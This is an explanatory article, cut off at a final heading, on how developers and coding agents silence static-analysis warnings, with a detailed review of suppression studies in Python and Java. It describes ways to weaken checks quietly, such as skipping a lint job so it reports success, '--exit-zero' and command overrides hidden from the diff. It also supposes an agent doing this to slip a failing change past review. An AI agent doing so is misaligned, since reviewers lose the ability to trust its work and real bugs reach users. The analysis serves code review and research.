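# How coding agents can weaken a repository's own checks: evidence from developers who suppress warnings

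## Checks inside a repository and the ways to silence them

A software repository is a team's shared store of source code and the history of its changes. Many repositories also contain checks, which are automatic tests of the code, and settings files that control which checks run and how strictly. Anyone who can edit the code can usually edit these files too, so a programmer whose change fails a check can make the failure go away by changing either the code or the check. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little human help, has the same choice.

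A static analyzer is a program that looks for problems in source code without running it. Examples in the static analysis chapter of Google's book about its own engineering practice include arithmetic that overflows and tests that never run. A linter is a light static analyzer that looks for both probable bugs and style problems. A type checker is a static analyzer that checks only whether the program uses each value in a way that fits its type, such as number or text. For example, it reports an error if the code adds the number 5 to the text "7". A test suite runs the code and compares the results with the right answers. An example in a testing chapter from Google checks that a function for recognizing primes returns false for 0 and 1 and true for 2 and 3.

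A warning is a single report from a static analyzer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, define it by its file, line and kind of problem. A suppression comment is a comment or annotation in the code that tells the analyzer not to report a given warning there. Analyzers support suppression because their warnings are often wrong. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, cite estimates that 18% to 86% of warnings, depending on the tool, are false positives, meaning they report problems that do not exist.

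Continuous integration is a service that runs a repository's checks each time somebody proposes a change. On the hosting site GitHub, such a proposal is called a pull request, and other people review it before it joins the main code. Some pull requests now come from GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot. The reviewer works from a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes, and GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends going through it one file at a time. A merge gate is a rule that blocks the change until certain checks pass. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a team can set one up by marking those checks as required.

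### One warning and five responses

Suppose an online shop keeps its tax rate in a small file, and a programmer writes this Python function to read it:

```python
def load_tax_rate(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return float(f.read())
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The function is meant to charge no tax when the file is missing. But Python raises exceptions to signal many kinds of failure, and `except Exception` catches nearly all of them. If someone types "19%" into the file instead of "0.19", the conversion to a number fails, the function returns zero, and the shop stops charging tax without an error message. A misspelled variable name inside the `try` block would be hidden in the same way. The linter Pylint has a warning for this, and its *broad-exception-caught / W0718* lists hidden bugs and harder debugging as the dangers. Ruff, a linter made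 by the company Astral, has an equivalent rule with the code BLE001. According to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, the rule exempts handlers that raise the exception again or log it with its traceback. The tax function does neither, so Ruff reports a violation and exits with status 1, the continuous integration job fails, and the gate blocks the merge. Programmers often silence this kind of warning, which accounts for 18.4% of the suppressions that Hu and colleagues counted in Python projects.

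The programmer now has several ways forward. The table orders them from narrowest to broadest, with the Ruff syntax from Astral's *The Ruff Linter*.

| Response | Typical edit | What the reviewer sees in the diff | Future warnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | `except FileNotFoundError:` | One changed line of code | None |
| Suppress one kind on one line | `except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001` | A comment on the line at issue | Broad-exception warnings on that line |
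| Suppress a whole file | `# ruff: noqa: BLE001` | One new line, usually near the top of the file | Broad-exception warnings anywhere in the file |
| Turn the rule off | `ignore = ["BLE001"]` | One line in a settings file | Broad-exception warnings anywhere in the project |
| Stop running the linter | A condition that skips the job | A line or two in the continuous integration file | Every kind of warning, everywhere |

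The fix triggers no warnings, but someone has to decide which failures the function should expect, which requires knowledge that isn't in the warning. For example, they must decide whether to treat a file that exists but cannot be opened the same as a missing one. A poor fix also passes the check. Because the rule exempts logged exceptions, a programmer can add a logging call and still return zero, so the failure is logged but the shop still charges no tax.

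The main advantage of a suppression comment is that it sits on the line the reviewer is reading. `# noqa` hides every kind of warning on that line unless a warning code follows it. Type checkers accept a similar comment, `# type: ignore`, and Thinking in Types' *Error Suppression* recommends adding an error code to it for the same reason. Even a comment that names a code still applies after the surrounding code changes. If someone later adds twenty lines to a `try` block, a comment on its exception handler will still suppress the linter's warning. Google's Python style guide warns that the larger a `try` block grows, the more likely it is to hide a real error.

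A whole-file suppression can hide problems added in later pull requests. The reviewer of the first one sees the new line at the top of the file. Months later, another programmer adds a second broad handler three hundred lines further down, and that diff contains neither a warning nor a suppression comment. Leaving out the rule code, as in `# ruff: noqa`, suppresses every rule in the file. Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that its strongest suppression, the `skip-file` comment, at least produces an information message recording that the linter ignored the file. Ruff can also exempt a file by its path in the project's settings, and then nothing in the file itself shows that it is exempt.

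Turning the rule off moves the edit away from the function, though a reviewer who knows the project may still catch it. In one pull request, openly titled *Allow broad exceptions in pylint*, a reviewer asked why the author did not keep the check and adjust its configuration instead. Changing the command that runs the checks is less visible. Ruff's command-line options override its settings file, so changing the command to `ruff check --select F401` enforces only the rule against unused imports. The settings file still lists the other rules and, because it has not changed, does not appear in the diff.

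Whether code can be merged after someone stops the linter depends on how they stop it. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the check is required. A one-line condition on the job is therefore enough to let the tax function through. Adding `--exit-zero` to the Ruff command also works, because Ruff then prints its warnings as before but exits with status 0, which counts as a pass. But if a path filter skips the whole workflow (the larger unit that contains jobs), its required checks stay pending and block the merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*.

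### Weakening and quiet weakening

Weakening a check means making a change that would cause it to miss real problems it would have reported before. Quiet weakening means doing this without giving reviewers a reason in a comment, the commit message or the pull request description.

The first definition depends on what counts as a "real" problem, which is difficult to decide. Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it. It uses the rate of these, just below 5% across its main analysis platform, to decide which analyzers to keep. This measure works for judging analyzers, but not for judging the people and agents who respond to them. Anyone who suppressed a warning without fixing the code would turn it into a false positive, so no suppression would ever count as weakening a check. Whether a problem is real has to depend on whether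 the code could do something its maintainers would not want, as the tax function could.

Switching a check from blocking to non-blocking counts as weakening here because the gate no longer receives the reports it used to. A linter that runs with `--exit-zero` still prints all its warnings, but the gate acts only on the exit status, and people may not act on the printed warnings at all. Byers (2024), in *Thoughts on making pylint non-blocking*, asked fellow developers of the Chromium browser whether Pylint should stop blocking changes there. Mike Frysinger answered that people ignore warnings that do not block, new ones pile up among the old, and eventually even well-meaning developers give up. He had seen this happen repeatedly in ChromeOS projects. This is one engineer's experience, but it is plausible. The Chromium change would not have been a quiet one, because Byers gave the group reasons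 for it and developers openly argued for and against it.

Whether a suppression weakens a check depends on what was being reported before it was added. Ruff's `--add-noqa` command writes a suppression comment on every line with a violation, and Astral recommends it to teams that are moving an existing codebase to Ruff. Using it during the move weakens nothing if no linter was already reporting those violations, but it does weaken the checks if Ruff is replacing an older linter with the same rules. In a repository where code must already pass Ruff before it can be merged, the same command lets the current pull request through with its violations unfixed.

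### Hard cases

A documented false positive is the easiest of the awkward cases. Google's style guide includes a Python method named `do_PUT`, which breaks Pylint's naming rule because an outside interface dictates the name. A comment on that line suppresses the one warning and gives the reason. The suppression hides no real problem, so the check is as strong as before. Putting the same suppression at the top of the file would have weakened the check, even with a good reason, because it would also have covered any badly named functions added later.

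Code that the team did not write, or that a program generated, is a harder case. Hu and colleagues describe a boilerplate Java class that app developers must include to use a debugging tool but whose contents they do not control. Warnings about such code can be correct and still be useless to the developers. Excluding it from analysis is often sensible, but if it contains real faults, the exclusion is weakening under the definition. It seems better to accept that result than to change the definition to avoid it, because "weakening" describes an effect and leaves open whether the exclusion was worthwhile. The breadth of the exclusion is worth checking in any case. The Pylint settings of Cobalt, a Google project, skip anything named `third_party`. Because the setting matches bare names rather than full paths, the linter would also skip hand-written code in a directory of that name anywhere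 in the tree.

Teams also turn off rules they have outgrown. Google switched off an HTML linter that was wrong so often that developers habitually hid its output. In the Chromium discussion, the main complaint was about Pylint's limit on line length, which a separate check already covered. Removing such a rule loses few reports of real problems, so it barely weakens the checks, if at all. The hard question is who decides that a rule is obsolete. A team that has used a rule for years is in a decent position to judge, but a person or agent whose pull request is blocked by the rule has an obvious interest in the answer.

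The last case is a correct suppression with no reason given, and it brings back the broad exception:

```python
def run_all(jobs, failures):
    for job in jobs:
        try:
            job()
        except Exception as error:  # noqa: BLE001
            failures.append((job, error))
```

This function runs a list of unrelated jobs. One broken job should not stop the others, and nobody can list in advance every way a job might fail. Google's style guide forbids catching `Exception` except in two cases. One is an "isolation point" like this, where the program records failures and keeps them from spreading, so the suppression comment is right here. In the tax function, the same comment would hide a bug that costs money. A tool that counts suppression comments treats the two the same, and so may a reviewer who reads only the changed line.

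The comment in `run_all` gives no reason, but it is not quiet weakening, because it weakens nothing. A study that counts every unexplained suppression as quiet weakening will therefore count too many. Under Google's guide, a suppression needs an explanation only where the warning's name does not make the reason clear, so some unexplained suppressions follow the rules. A suppression with a stated reason can also weaken a check. For example, someone could write "false positive" beside the suppression in the tax function. The reason would be false, but the weakening would not be quiet, because a reviewer could test the claim against the code.

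The risk of a suppression also depends on which rule it silences. The developer Dan Abramov considers suppressions necessary when a rule is wrong or too strict, but he warns that some rules are very dangerous to suppress and says he has broken things with suppressions he thought were safe. The preview version of Ruff makes a similar distinction by sorting rules into categories. Astral, Ruff's developer, advises fixing violations in the "correctness" category rather than suppressing them, but describes the "security" rules as deliberately prone to false alarms.

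Neither definition mentions an intent to deceive. Whether an agent skips the lint job because it misunderstood the task or to get a failing change past review, the diff may be identical, and the same bugs will get through. Often, nobody decided to hide a particular warning. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression had come to hide additional warnings, 34 of them at the level of the whole file. In 36 of the 59, one person added the suppression and another made the later edit it covered. One whole-file suppression, at line 15 of a test file, hid three warnings when a developer added it and later came to hide 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down.

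## How many suppression comments developers write, and how long they last

Most of what researchers know about how many suppression comments developers write and how long they last comes from a study by Hu and colleagues. They counted Pylint suppressions in 46 Python projects, then followed ten of those projects through their histories. They found that about half of the comments in the ten projects hide no warning.

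### How the study works

The researchers searched 281 popular Python projects on GitHub for the word "pylint" and read the matches by hand. They found evidence, such as a settings file, that developers used Pylint in 46 of the projects, which together contain 6.69 million lines of Python. To follow suppressions over time, they randomly picked ten projects from those with at least 30 suppressions and at least 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the repository), but made an exception for one project with 967 commits. They also left out repositories that were not real software, such as tutorials and collections of interview questions.

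In the study, a suppression has the same three parts as a warning: a file, a line and a kind of problem. The line is the one that contains the comment, and the kind is the one the comment silences, so a comment that names two kinds counts as two suppressions. A suppression history consists of the commit that added the suppression and either the commit that deleted it or a note that it remained in the newest commit studied.

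A suppression comment is hard to trace through version control because, unlike a function or a class, it has no name. The researchers' algorithm first lists every suppression that a commit deletes, along with those still present at the end. It then runs the log command of Git, the version control program, on each suppression's line and takes the oldest result as the commit that added it. In the paper's example, a comment on a method of the class `PaperBag` appears in commit 10, moves five lines down in commit 25 because of code added above it, and disappears in commit 98. The history records commits 10 and 98 and ignores the move. The researchers checked 20 randomly chosen histories and found all of them correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

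The researchers also needed to know which warnings each comment hides. Pylint can print every warning it has suppressed and the line of the comment that suppressed it. Klocwork's *PY3.I0020* describes this output as a way to see what Pylint would report without the comments. The researchers used it to build what they call a suppression-warning map, *M*, the set of all pairs (*s*, *w*) in which suppression *s* hides warning *w*. A suppression is useless if it appears in no pair.

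### The counts

The 46 projects contained 7,357 suppressions, an average of 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code, or one for every six files. The project salt alone has 3,200 of them, while 14 projects have none. Density also varies widely: thumbor has 255 suppressions in 18,775 lines, about twelve times the average, and rasa has none in 116,615 lines. The size of a project is a poor guide to how many suppressions it will have. Hu and colleagues describe suppressions as roughly proportional to the amount of code, but they report a correlation of only 0.30. The average suggests that suppression is ordinary, but it is less useful as a benchmark for any one repository.

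Many of the comments silence low-stakes warnings. Conventions such as naming and layout account for 35.5% of the comments, and Pylint's `invalid-name` warning alone accounts for 639. Another 13.9% concern unused elements, such as imports that the code never uses. But 767 suppressions, about a tenth, silence warnings that the researchers class as runtime errors and bugs, and 39 silence security warnings.

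In the ten projects with long histories, the number of suppressions generally rises over time. Buildbot, for example, started with none and now has 157. The number rises partly because the code grows. Of 23 commits that added suppressions, 17 added them along with new code. Sudden jumps mostly come from commits in which developers set out to deal with the linter's warnings, fixing the ones they think worth fixing and suppressing the rest. One such commit in dvc added 55 suppressions. A jump in the count can therefore mean that a team has started to take its linter more seriously.

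### Lifetimes

The researchers extracted 2,146 suppression histories from the ten projects. More than 800 of the suppressions lasted less than 309 days. Developers who removed a suppression usually did so early, and those that lasted about a year tended to stay. Some suppressions in the code formatter yapf date from April 2015 and were still there in August 2023, although developers worked on the project throughout.

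These lifetimes are inexact because the researchers studied at most 1,000 consecutive commits per project, starting with the first commit that contained a suppression, to keep large projects from dominating. A comment written shortly before the end of that window has a short recorded lifetime even if it stayed in the code for years afterward. Medical researchers use survival analysis to correct for the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Hu and colleagues instead plot the recorded lifetimes and mark which suppressions nobody had removed, so their data do not give a typical lifespan.

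The window also biases the sample toward the early life of the larger projects. Buildbot contributes only 13 histories because most of its 157 suppressions came later. Two projects, dgl and kedro, supply just over half of the histories, so the broad pattern of early removal or long survival is plausible but depends heavily on the habits of two teams.

### Comments that hide nothing

In the newest commit of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warning. The paper illustrates how this happens with a class whose name breaks Python's naming convention:

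```python
class code_reader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
    def __init__(self, path):
        self.path = path
```

Pylint expects a class name like `CodeReader`, so it would normally raise an `invalid-name` warning on the first line. The comment hides that warning, and the map *M* contains a pair that links the two. Later a developer renames the class and forgets the comment:

```python
class CodeReader:  # pylint: disable=invalid-name
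    def __init__(self, path):
        self.path = path
```

The new name follows the convention, so Pylint raises no warning and the pair is no longer in the map. The suppression is now useless, and nobody notices it because deleting it would not change Pylint's report. Pylint has a message that lists useless suppressions, but it is off by default, according to the copy of Pylint's source code in the Fuchsia repository.

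How often a suppression is useless varies with how much code it covers:

| The comment applies to | Suppressions | Hiding nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole file | 104 | 38 | 36.5% |
| A class | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| A function | 61 | 29 | 47.5% |
| A block, such as one branch of an `if` | 674 | 409 | 60.7% |
| A single line | 1,027 | 473 | 46.1% |
| All levels | 1,873 | 952 | 50.8% |

Whole-file comments have the lowest share of useless suppressions, as one might expect, since a comment that covers more code has more chances to hide a warning. But the share does not fall steadily as the scope widens, because it is high for block-level comments. That high share comes mostly from two projects, dgl and thumbor, which account for 317 of the 409 useless block-level suppressions. In the other eight projects together, 38% of block-level suppressions are useless, which is close to the rate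 for whole files.

The projects differ even more than the levels do. In yapf, 136 of 138 suppressions hide no warning, while in kedro only 3 of 104 do. Every project has some such suppressions, and in six of the ten they are the majority, so the overall result doesn't depend on one neglected codebase.

A comment can also become useless without any change to the code it covers. Pylint's *Messages control* notes that as the tool improves and stops raising false positives, the comments that silenced them accumulate. Renaming a check can also make comments useless. Pylint's notes for version 2.16 record that the broad-exception check was renamed from `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`. The study found 99 suppressions under the old name and classed all of them as useless.

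That classification may be wrong. According to an issue in Pylint's tracker, Pylint has a mechanism for handling renamed checks by their old names. If it covers this check, the old comments still work, and the researchers may have missed the match because the names differ. Another 21 of the useless suppressions name a check called `g-missing-super-call`. According to Google's Python style guide, the prefix `g-` marks Google's own checks, so these comments may work when Google's engineers run their in-house version of the linter. If neither group counted as useless, the overall share would fall only from 50.8% to 44.4%.

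A suppression can also become useless while the problem it hid remains. Pylint's list of suppressed warnings leaves out any warning that the settings file has switched off. If a team turns off `invalid-name` for the whole project, every comment that silences `invalid-name` becomes useless, even though the badly named classes remain. The 952 useless suppressions could include problems that somebody solved, false positives that Pylint no longer raises, and problems that a broader setting now hides. The study doesn't give the proportions.

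### How a leftover comment hides a new warning

A useless suppression that covers one line does little harm as long as the line stays the same. A useless suppression that covers a file is riskier. Suppose the developer of `code_reader` had put the comment at the top of the file:

```python
# pylint: disable=invalid-name

class CodeReader:      # formerly code_reader
    ...

# 300 lines later, in another pull request
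class order_reader:
    ...
```

After the first class is renamed, the comment at the top no longer hides any warnings, but it still covers the whole file. When a colleague later adds `order_reader`, the comment hides the new warning. Here the only harm is an ugly name, but a leftover file-level comment for a rule about undefined variables would hide the warning about a bug that could crash the program. All 38 useless file-level suppressions in the table could hide new warnings in this way.

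Even a suppression comment that covers only one line and hides nothing can later start to hide a real warning. One project in the study had such a comment on line 121 for `arguments-differ`, a warning about methods whose parameters don't match those of the parent class. Then a developer changed the parent class on line 92, and the comment began to hide a real mismatch. The method had not changed, so a reviewer looking at the diff would have had little reason to think about the comment.

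To find such cases, Hu and colleagues compared each pair of consecutive commits that touched a file containing a suppression. They flagged the suppression if it hid more warnings in the newer version than in the older one. This produced 63 cases, of which they discarded four because a developer had only split one long line into several, turning one warning into many. The remaining 59, from 1,537 histories, are the unintended suppressions described earlier. Together they hid at least 184 additional warnings. Six of the 59 had been useless beforehand, like the one on line 121.

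File-level suppressions account for 34 of the 59 cases in which a suppression hid something new, though they make up only about 6% of the suppressions in the newest commits. Single-line suppressions make up more than half of the suppressions in those commits but account for only 4 of the cases. On average, 231 days passed between the commit that added the suppression and the one in which it hid something new, and the longest gap was about four years. In the paper's breakdown by distance, 86% of the newly hidden warnings are more than 100 lines from the comment. However, that breakdown adds up to 1,130 warnings, which is hard to reconcile with "at least 184", so it may count them differently, and its rough pattern is probably more reliable than its exact numbers.

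The count of 59 misses some cases because the method compares totals, which stay the same if a developer fixes one hidden warning in the same commit that introduces another. The count may also be too high, because some of the cases may have been intended, and the researchers call them only "potentially" unintended. In the test file described earlier, the comment at the top silences warnings about access to private attributes. Tests often need this access, so the developer who wrote the comment may well have meant it to cover every later test in the file, even though nobody decided individually to hide each of the 56 later warnings.

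### Why a falling count proves little

The counts generally rise but sometimes drop sharply, and the reasons for a drop matter when using the count to judge a policy. The developers of dgl once deleted 199 files in a single commit, which cut the number of suppressions from 530 to 230 without improving any of the remaining code. Dividing the count by the number of lines of code would correct for much of the effect of such deletions.

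In kedro, the study's count of suppressions fell from 290 to 105 when the project replaced Pylint with Ruff. According to the GitHub discussion *Introducing ruff as a linter to replace pylint, flake8 and isort*, the developer who made the change applied the obvious and meaningful fixes and suppressed the remaining warnings. A reviewer who had gone through most of the changed files remarked that the edits mostly just turned `# pylint: disable` into `# noqa`. Many of the 185 suppressions that disappeared from the count therefore probably still exist in Ruff's notation.

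Kedro has the best score for useless suppressions. In its newest commit, 101 of its 104 Pylint suppressions count as useful, because Pylint would raise the warnings if someone ran it without them. But kedro removed Pylint from its continuous integration when it moved to Ruff, so those comments no longer affect the checks that decide whether code can be merged, and in practice they may be among the most pointless in any of the projects.

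The count can also fall because developers clean up suppressions, as a policy's supporters would hope. Even then, developers remove them for different reasons. Hu and colleagues looked at 23 commits that removed suppressions. In nine, developers removed the suppression incidentally while making a larger change. In eight, they removed suppressions that had become useless. They had fixed the underlying problem in only five. Removing a useless suppression is worthwhile because it could otherwise hide a future warning, but it doesn't change what the linter reports today.

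The most misleading drop in the number of suppression comments would occur if a team turned off a rule for the whole project in the settings file. Comments suppressing that rule would no longer be needed, and a developer might delete them all. The count would then fall, perhaps by hundreds, even though the check had become much weaker. The study doesn't report a case of this, but it would have been hard to recognize from comments alone.

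Suppose a team starts to require a written reason for every suppression, and the count halves within a year. The developers may have fixed a lot of code, or they may have deleted an old module, changed linters, cleared out dead comments or switched off an unpopular rule. The team could check for improvement more reliably by running the same version of the same analyzer on the code from before and after, with a fixed set of rules and all suppressions ignored. If the number of warnings per line has fallen too, the code has probably improved by the linter's standards; otherwise it probably hasn't. Even a real improvement might have happened without the policy, so the team would also need to compare the project with similar ones.

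### Beyond Pylint and popular Python projects

The results on lifetimes, useless comments and unintended suppressions all come from the histories, which cover only one linter. The projects are popular, and the ten that supply the histories each had to have at least 30 suppressions. Those ten average 1.7 suppressions per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.1 in the full sample. The rates of useless and unintended suppressions may differ in small private codebases or in projects that rarely suppress warnings.

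Leaving out the settings files is probably the most serious gap. Hu and colleagues report that 26 of their 46 projects filter warnings there. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the settings of 3,094 popular Python projects and found that 76.0% of the 651 that configure Pylint use the option that switches rules off. A project with no suppression comments could have very clean code or a very permissive settings file, and counting comments doesn't show which.

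The 50.8% figure may not hold for other tools. In the same survey, only 3.2% of the Pylint projects turn on Pylint's report of useless suppressions, while 35.6% of the 1,086 projects that configure the type checker Mypy turn on the equivalent option, `warn_unused_ignores`. (Hu and colleagues mistakenly list Mypy among the analyzers without such an option.) Developers who are told about useless suppressions presumably delete more of them, so they may well be rarer in Mypy projects, though nobody seems to have counted.

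The evidence for other languages is thin. Hu and colleagues cover Java and JavaScript through 46 student projects, in which they counted 240 warnings that the students chose not to fix. These are not comments in the code and have no history to trace. Liargkovas and colleagues studied how developers suppress warnings from the Java analyzers FindBugs and SpotBugs, both through configuration and through annotations in the code. They found that each project typically suppresses only a small portion of the bug patterns these tools look for. This finding describes the variety of what developers suppress, so it can't be compared with a count of comments per 1,000 lines.

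Older evidence also suggests that Java annotations outlive their purpose. *Characterizing the Usage, Evolution and Impact of Java Annotations in Practice* (2018) examined 384 changes in which developers deleted an annotation. In 59 of them (15.4%), the annotation was redundant, either from the start or because of other edits. The sample covers all kinds of annotations, so it doesn't give a rate for suppressions. The developers of Java itself evidently consider leftover suppressions a problem, since Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, defends the design of a proposed compiler warning for unnecessary ones.

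Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Rust, Go or C#. The nearest work on Rust, *Unleashing the Power of Clippy in Real-World Rust Projects* (2023), maps the warnings that the linter Clippy raises across projects in Rust's public package registry, but not the ones that developers silence. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) shows why silenced warnings matter too. The benchmark scores programs that translate C into Rust partly by the number of Clippy warnings in their output. Rust code can silence Clippy with an `allow` attribute, on one item or across a whole file, and the score does not distinguish justified attributes from unjustified ones. The paper acknowledges that a translator could therefore "game" the metric by overusing them.

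## Why developers suppress warnings

A suppression comment usually names the warning it hides but not the reason. Hu and colleagues searched commit messages for explanations and found that these often didn't help either, so researchers have to ask developers or infer their reasons from the code. There are four kinds of reason: the tool may be wrong, the warning may be correct but not matter in this code, the developer may be putting off fixing a real problem, or the developer may misunderstand the message. Suppressing a postponed or misunderstood warning leaves a real problem in the code, while suppressing a false or irrelevant one usually does not.

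### An example of each reason

Some of the students in the study by Hu and colleagues ran PMD, an analyzer for Java and JavaScript, on code like this:

```javascript
async function listEvents(req, res) {
  try {
    const events = await db.collection('event').find().toArray();
    res.status(200).send(events);
  } catch (err) {
    res.status(400).send('No events');
  }
}
```

PMD reported the `try`/`catch` as an unnecessary block because the parser it relied on could not handle the keywords `async` and `await` and dropped some of the statements inside. A student who followed the advice would have removed the error handling. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a paper about repairing warnings automatically, gives a similar example in Java. The analyzer SonarQube reported a private field as unused, and its documentation recommended deleting such fields, but deleting this one broke the program. A later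 version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

In the next example, the tool is right but the warning may not matter:

```java
@SuppressFBWarnings("HE_EQUALS_USE_HASHCODE")
class Coordinate {
    int x, y;

    @Override
    public boolean equals(Object other) {
        return other instanceof Coordinate c && c.x == x && c.y == y;
    }
}
```

The class defines when two coordinates are equal but does not define a matching hash code, the number that some Java collections use to look up objects. A `HashSet` could therefore store the same coordinate twice. If the program only compares coordinates directly, the missing hash code does no harm. Liargkovas and colleagues give this as a prime example of a warning that can be accurate but irrelevant. The suppression is harmless only as long as nobody puts coordinates in a `HashSet`, and anyone who later does will not see the warning.

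A postponed problem can look like this:

```python
def export_report(rows, path):
    f = open(path, "w")  # pylint: disable=consider-using-with
    for row in rows:
        f.write(format_row(row))
    f.close()
```

If `format_row` fails partway through, the function never reaches `f.close()`, and the file may stay open with some rows missing. Python's `with` statement would close the file whether or not `format_row` fails. The change takes a minute, but a developer with something more urgent to do might add the suppression comment and plan to fix the code later.

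The last example involves a misunderstanding:

```javascript
function Account(owner) {
  this.owner = owner;
}

const account = Account('Ada');  // eslint-disable-line new-cap
```

The last line should read `new Account('Ada')`. Without `new`, JavaScript creates no account object, and `account` is undefined. Hu and colleagues found that the warning for this mistake wrongly suggested renaming the constructor instead of adding `new`. A developer who was happy with the name could easily mistake the warning for a style complaint and suppress it, leaving the bug in place.

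### Suppressions in 1,425 Java projects

Liargkovas and colleagues conducted the largest study of why developers suppress warnings. They ranked Java repositories on GitHub by how closely their development practices resembled those of large organizations, then worked down the list looking for projects that used FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They stopped after 100 misses in a row, having searched 12,720 repositories and found 1,425 that referred to one of the tools.

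The researchers found that only about one project in six suppressed warnings through exclusions in settings files or annotations in code. Exclusions appeared in 168 projects and annotations in 91, with 20 projects using both. The settings files contained 5,139 entries, and the code contained 2,329 annotations. The researchers counted an entry or annotation that names a whole category of warnings once for each specific kind in it, which gave 8,298 suppressions in settings files and 2,943 in annotations.

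Most exclusions in settings files applied to a class (about 41%) or a method (35%), while only about one in nine covered the whole project. These shares are approximate because the published counts for settings files add up to slightly more than their total. Of the annotations, 48% applied to a method, 39% to a class and 11% to a field. Warnings about bad practice and about style each made up 22% of the suppressions in settings files, and security warnings made up 4%.

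To find out why developers suppressed the warnings, two of the researchers independently read the code behind random samples of 368 suppressions from settings files and 340 from annotations. They agreed on 84% of the first sample and 91% of the second, and settled the rest by discussion.

| Category | Settings files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Unactionable: wrong tool assumption | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
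| Unactionable: test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| Unactionable: outside the scope of analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |
| Technical debt: easy to fix | 53 (14%) | 96 (28%) |
| Technical debt: needs major restructuring | 48 (13%) | 20 (6%) |
| Total | 368 | 340 |

"Unactionable" warnings are those where the code matches the tool's description of a problem but doesn't need to change. They make up 68% of the settings sample and 61% of the annotation sample. Technical debt, meaning correct warnings that developers ignored, makes up 27% of the settings sample and 34% of the annotation sample. The paper prints the debt total for annotations as 101, which is the total for settings files. The two debt rows for annotations add up to 116, which matches the printed 34% and the sample size.

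The high agreement shows that the two researchers applied the categories consistently, but they did not ask the developers for their reasons. Their definition of technical debt covers problems ignored for lack of time, money or understanding, so the category combines postponed warnings with misunderstood ones. That was probably unavoidable, since a developer who misreads a message and one who is in a hurry can leave identical annotations on identical code. The categories also omit useless suppressions, although Hu and colleagues found many in Python projects.

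### Why Hu and colleagues found more false positives

Liargkovas and colleagues conclude that false positives account for only a small part of suppressions. But Hu and colleagues found that false positives were the most common reason, at 34.4%, and later researchers have repeated this finding. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), for example, lists false positives first among the reasons Hu and colleagues found.

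Hu and colleagues had two very different sources. For Python, they examined 23 commits that added suppressions and wrote to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied. Together these gave them 206 suppressed warnings from 33 commits. For Java and JavaScript, they used the reports of students who had run several analyzers on their course projects and had to justify every warning they left unfixed. Sorting the categories of both studies into the four reasons gives the following shares:

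| Reason | Java settings files | Java annotations | Python comments | Student projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is wrong | 5% | 4% | 31% | 38% |
| Right, but does not matter here | 68% | 61% | 40% | 46% |
| Real, but postponed | 27% | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| Misunderstood | Included in postponed | Included in postponed | 6% | 8% |
| Unknown | None | None | 11% | None |

The placement of some categories is debatable. For example, the 13% of Python suppressions counted as postponements are almost all warnings that Hu and colleagues label "high effort, low importance", such as those about 21 undocumented methods that the developers thought needed no documentation. Someone could reasonably count warnings with that label as unimportant instead, which would leave almost no postponements among the Python suppressions.

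The studies probably disagree mostly because they define false positives differently. Liargkovas and colleagues use a separate category, "wrong tool assumption", for warnings that match a real pattern but rest on an assumption that does not hold in this code. Hu and colleagues seem to count many such warnings as false positives. In one of their examples, PMD treated tests written for Espresso, an Android testing framework, as ordinary tests in the JUnit framework, so its warnings about Espresso's assertions were wrong. Adding wrong tool assumptions to false positives raises the Java figures to 45% for settings files and 38% for annotations, both above the 31% for Python. These totals are too high for a fair comparison, because wrong tool assumptions also include cases where the warning was right but the fix was not worth the effort. Liargkovas and colleagues don't report how many such cases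 there were, so the comparable figure for annotations could be between 4% and 38%.

The choice of tools and settings also matters. Of the 53 false positives in the students' JavaScript code, 51 came from the parser fault shown earlier. Without those 51, the false-positive share falls from 38% to 22% in the student projects and from 34% to 26% in the whole study. FindBugs and SpotBugs analyze compiled Java, so they are less likely to fail on unfamiliar syntax in the source code. Another 97 of the students' JavaScript warnings came from poorly chosen settings, such as a limit on code complexity far stricter than the usual recommendation.

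The students also had little opportunity to say they had postponed a problem, because they were told to fix every warning except those that were "truly unuseful". Hu and colleagues then excluded 34 of the 274 remaining warnings because the students had left them unfixed by mistake, which may have removed some cases of misunderstanding. The Python sample has a different bias. To find explanations, the researchers chose commits whose messages contained "lint", which favors developers who were deliberately working through their warnings over those who added a suppression comment in passing.

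The Python comments and Java annotations are the best pair to compare, since developers wrote both kinds of suppression in their own code. If wrong assumptions count as false positives, the two samples do not clearly conflict. The share of warnings that were either false or about something that did not need fixing matters more for policy, and it was similar in both samples, at about 70% of the Python cases and 66% of the Java annotations.

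Maintainers of security rules also often cite false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines rules that detect signs of attacks on computer systems. When a rule keeps flagging harmless activity, its maintainers can add an exclusion. Of 1,203 exclusions that the paper matched to a single commit, 30.9% had a commit message mentioning a reason such as a false positive, compared with 3.0% of ordinary revisions. The true share is probably higher because most of the messages are terse. This result doesn't contradict the low Java figures, because an alarm about harmless activity is a false positive in the broad sense.

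### Unclear messages, team rules and deadlines

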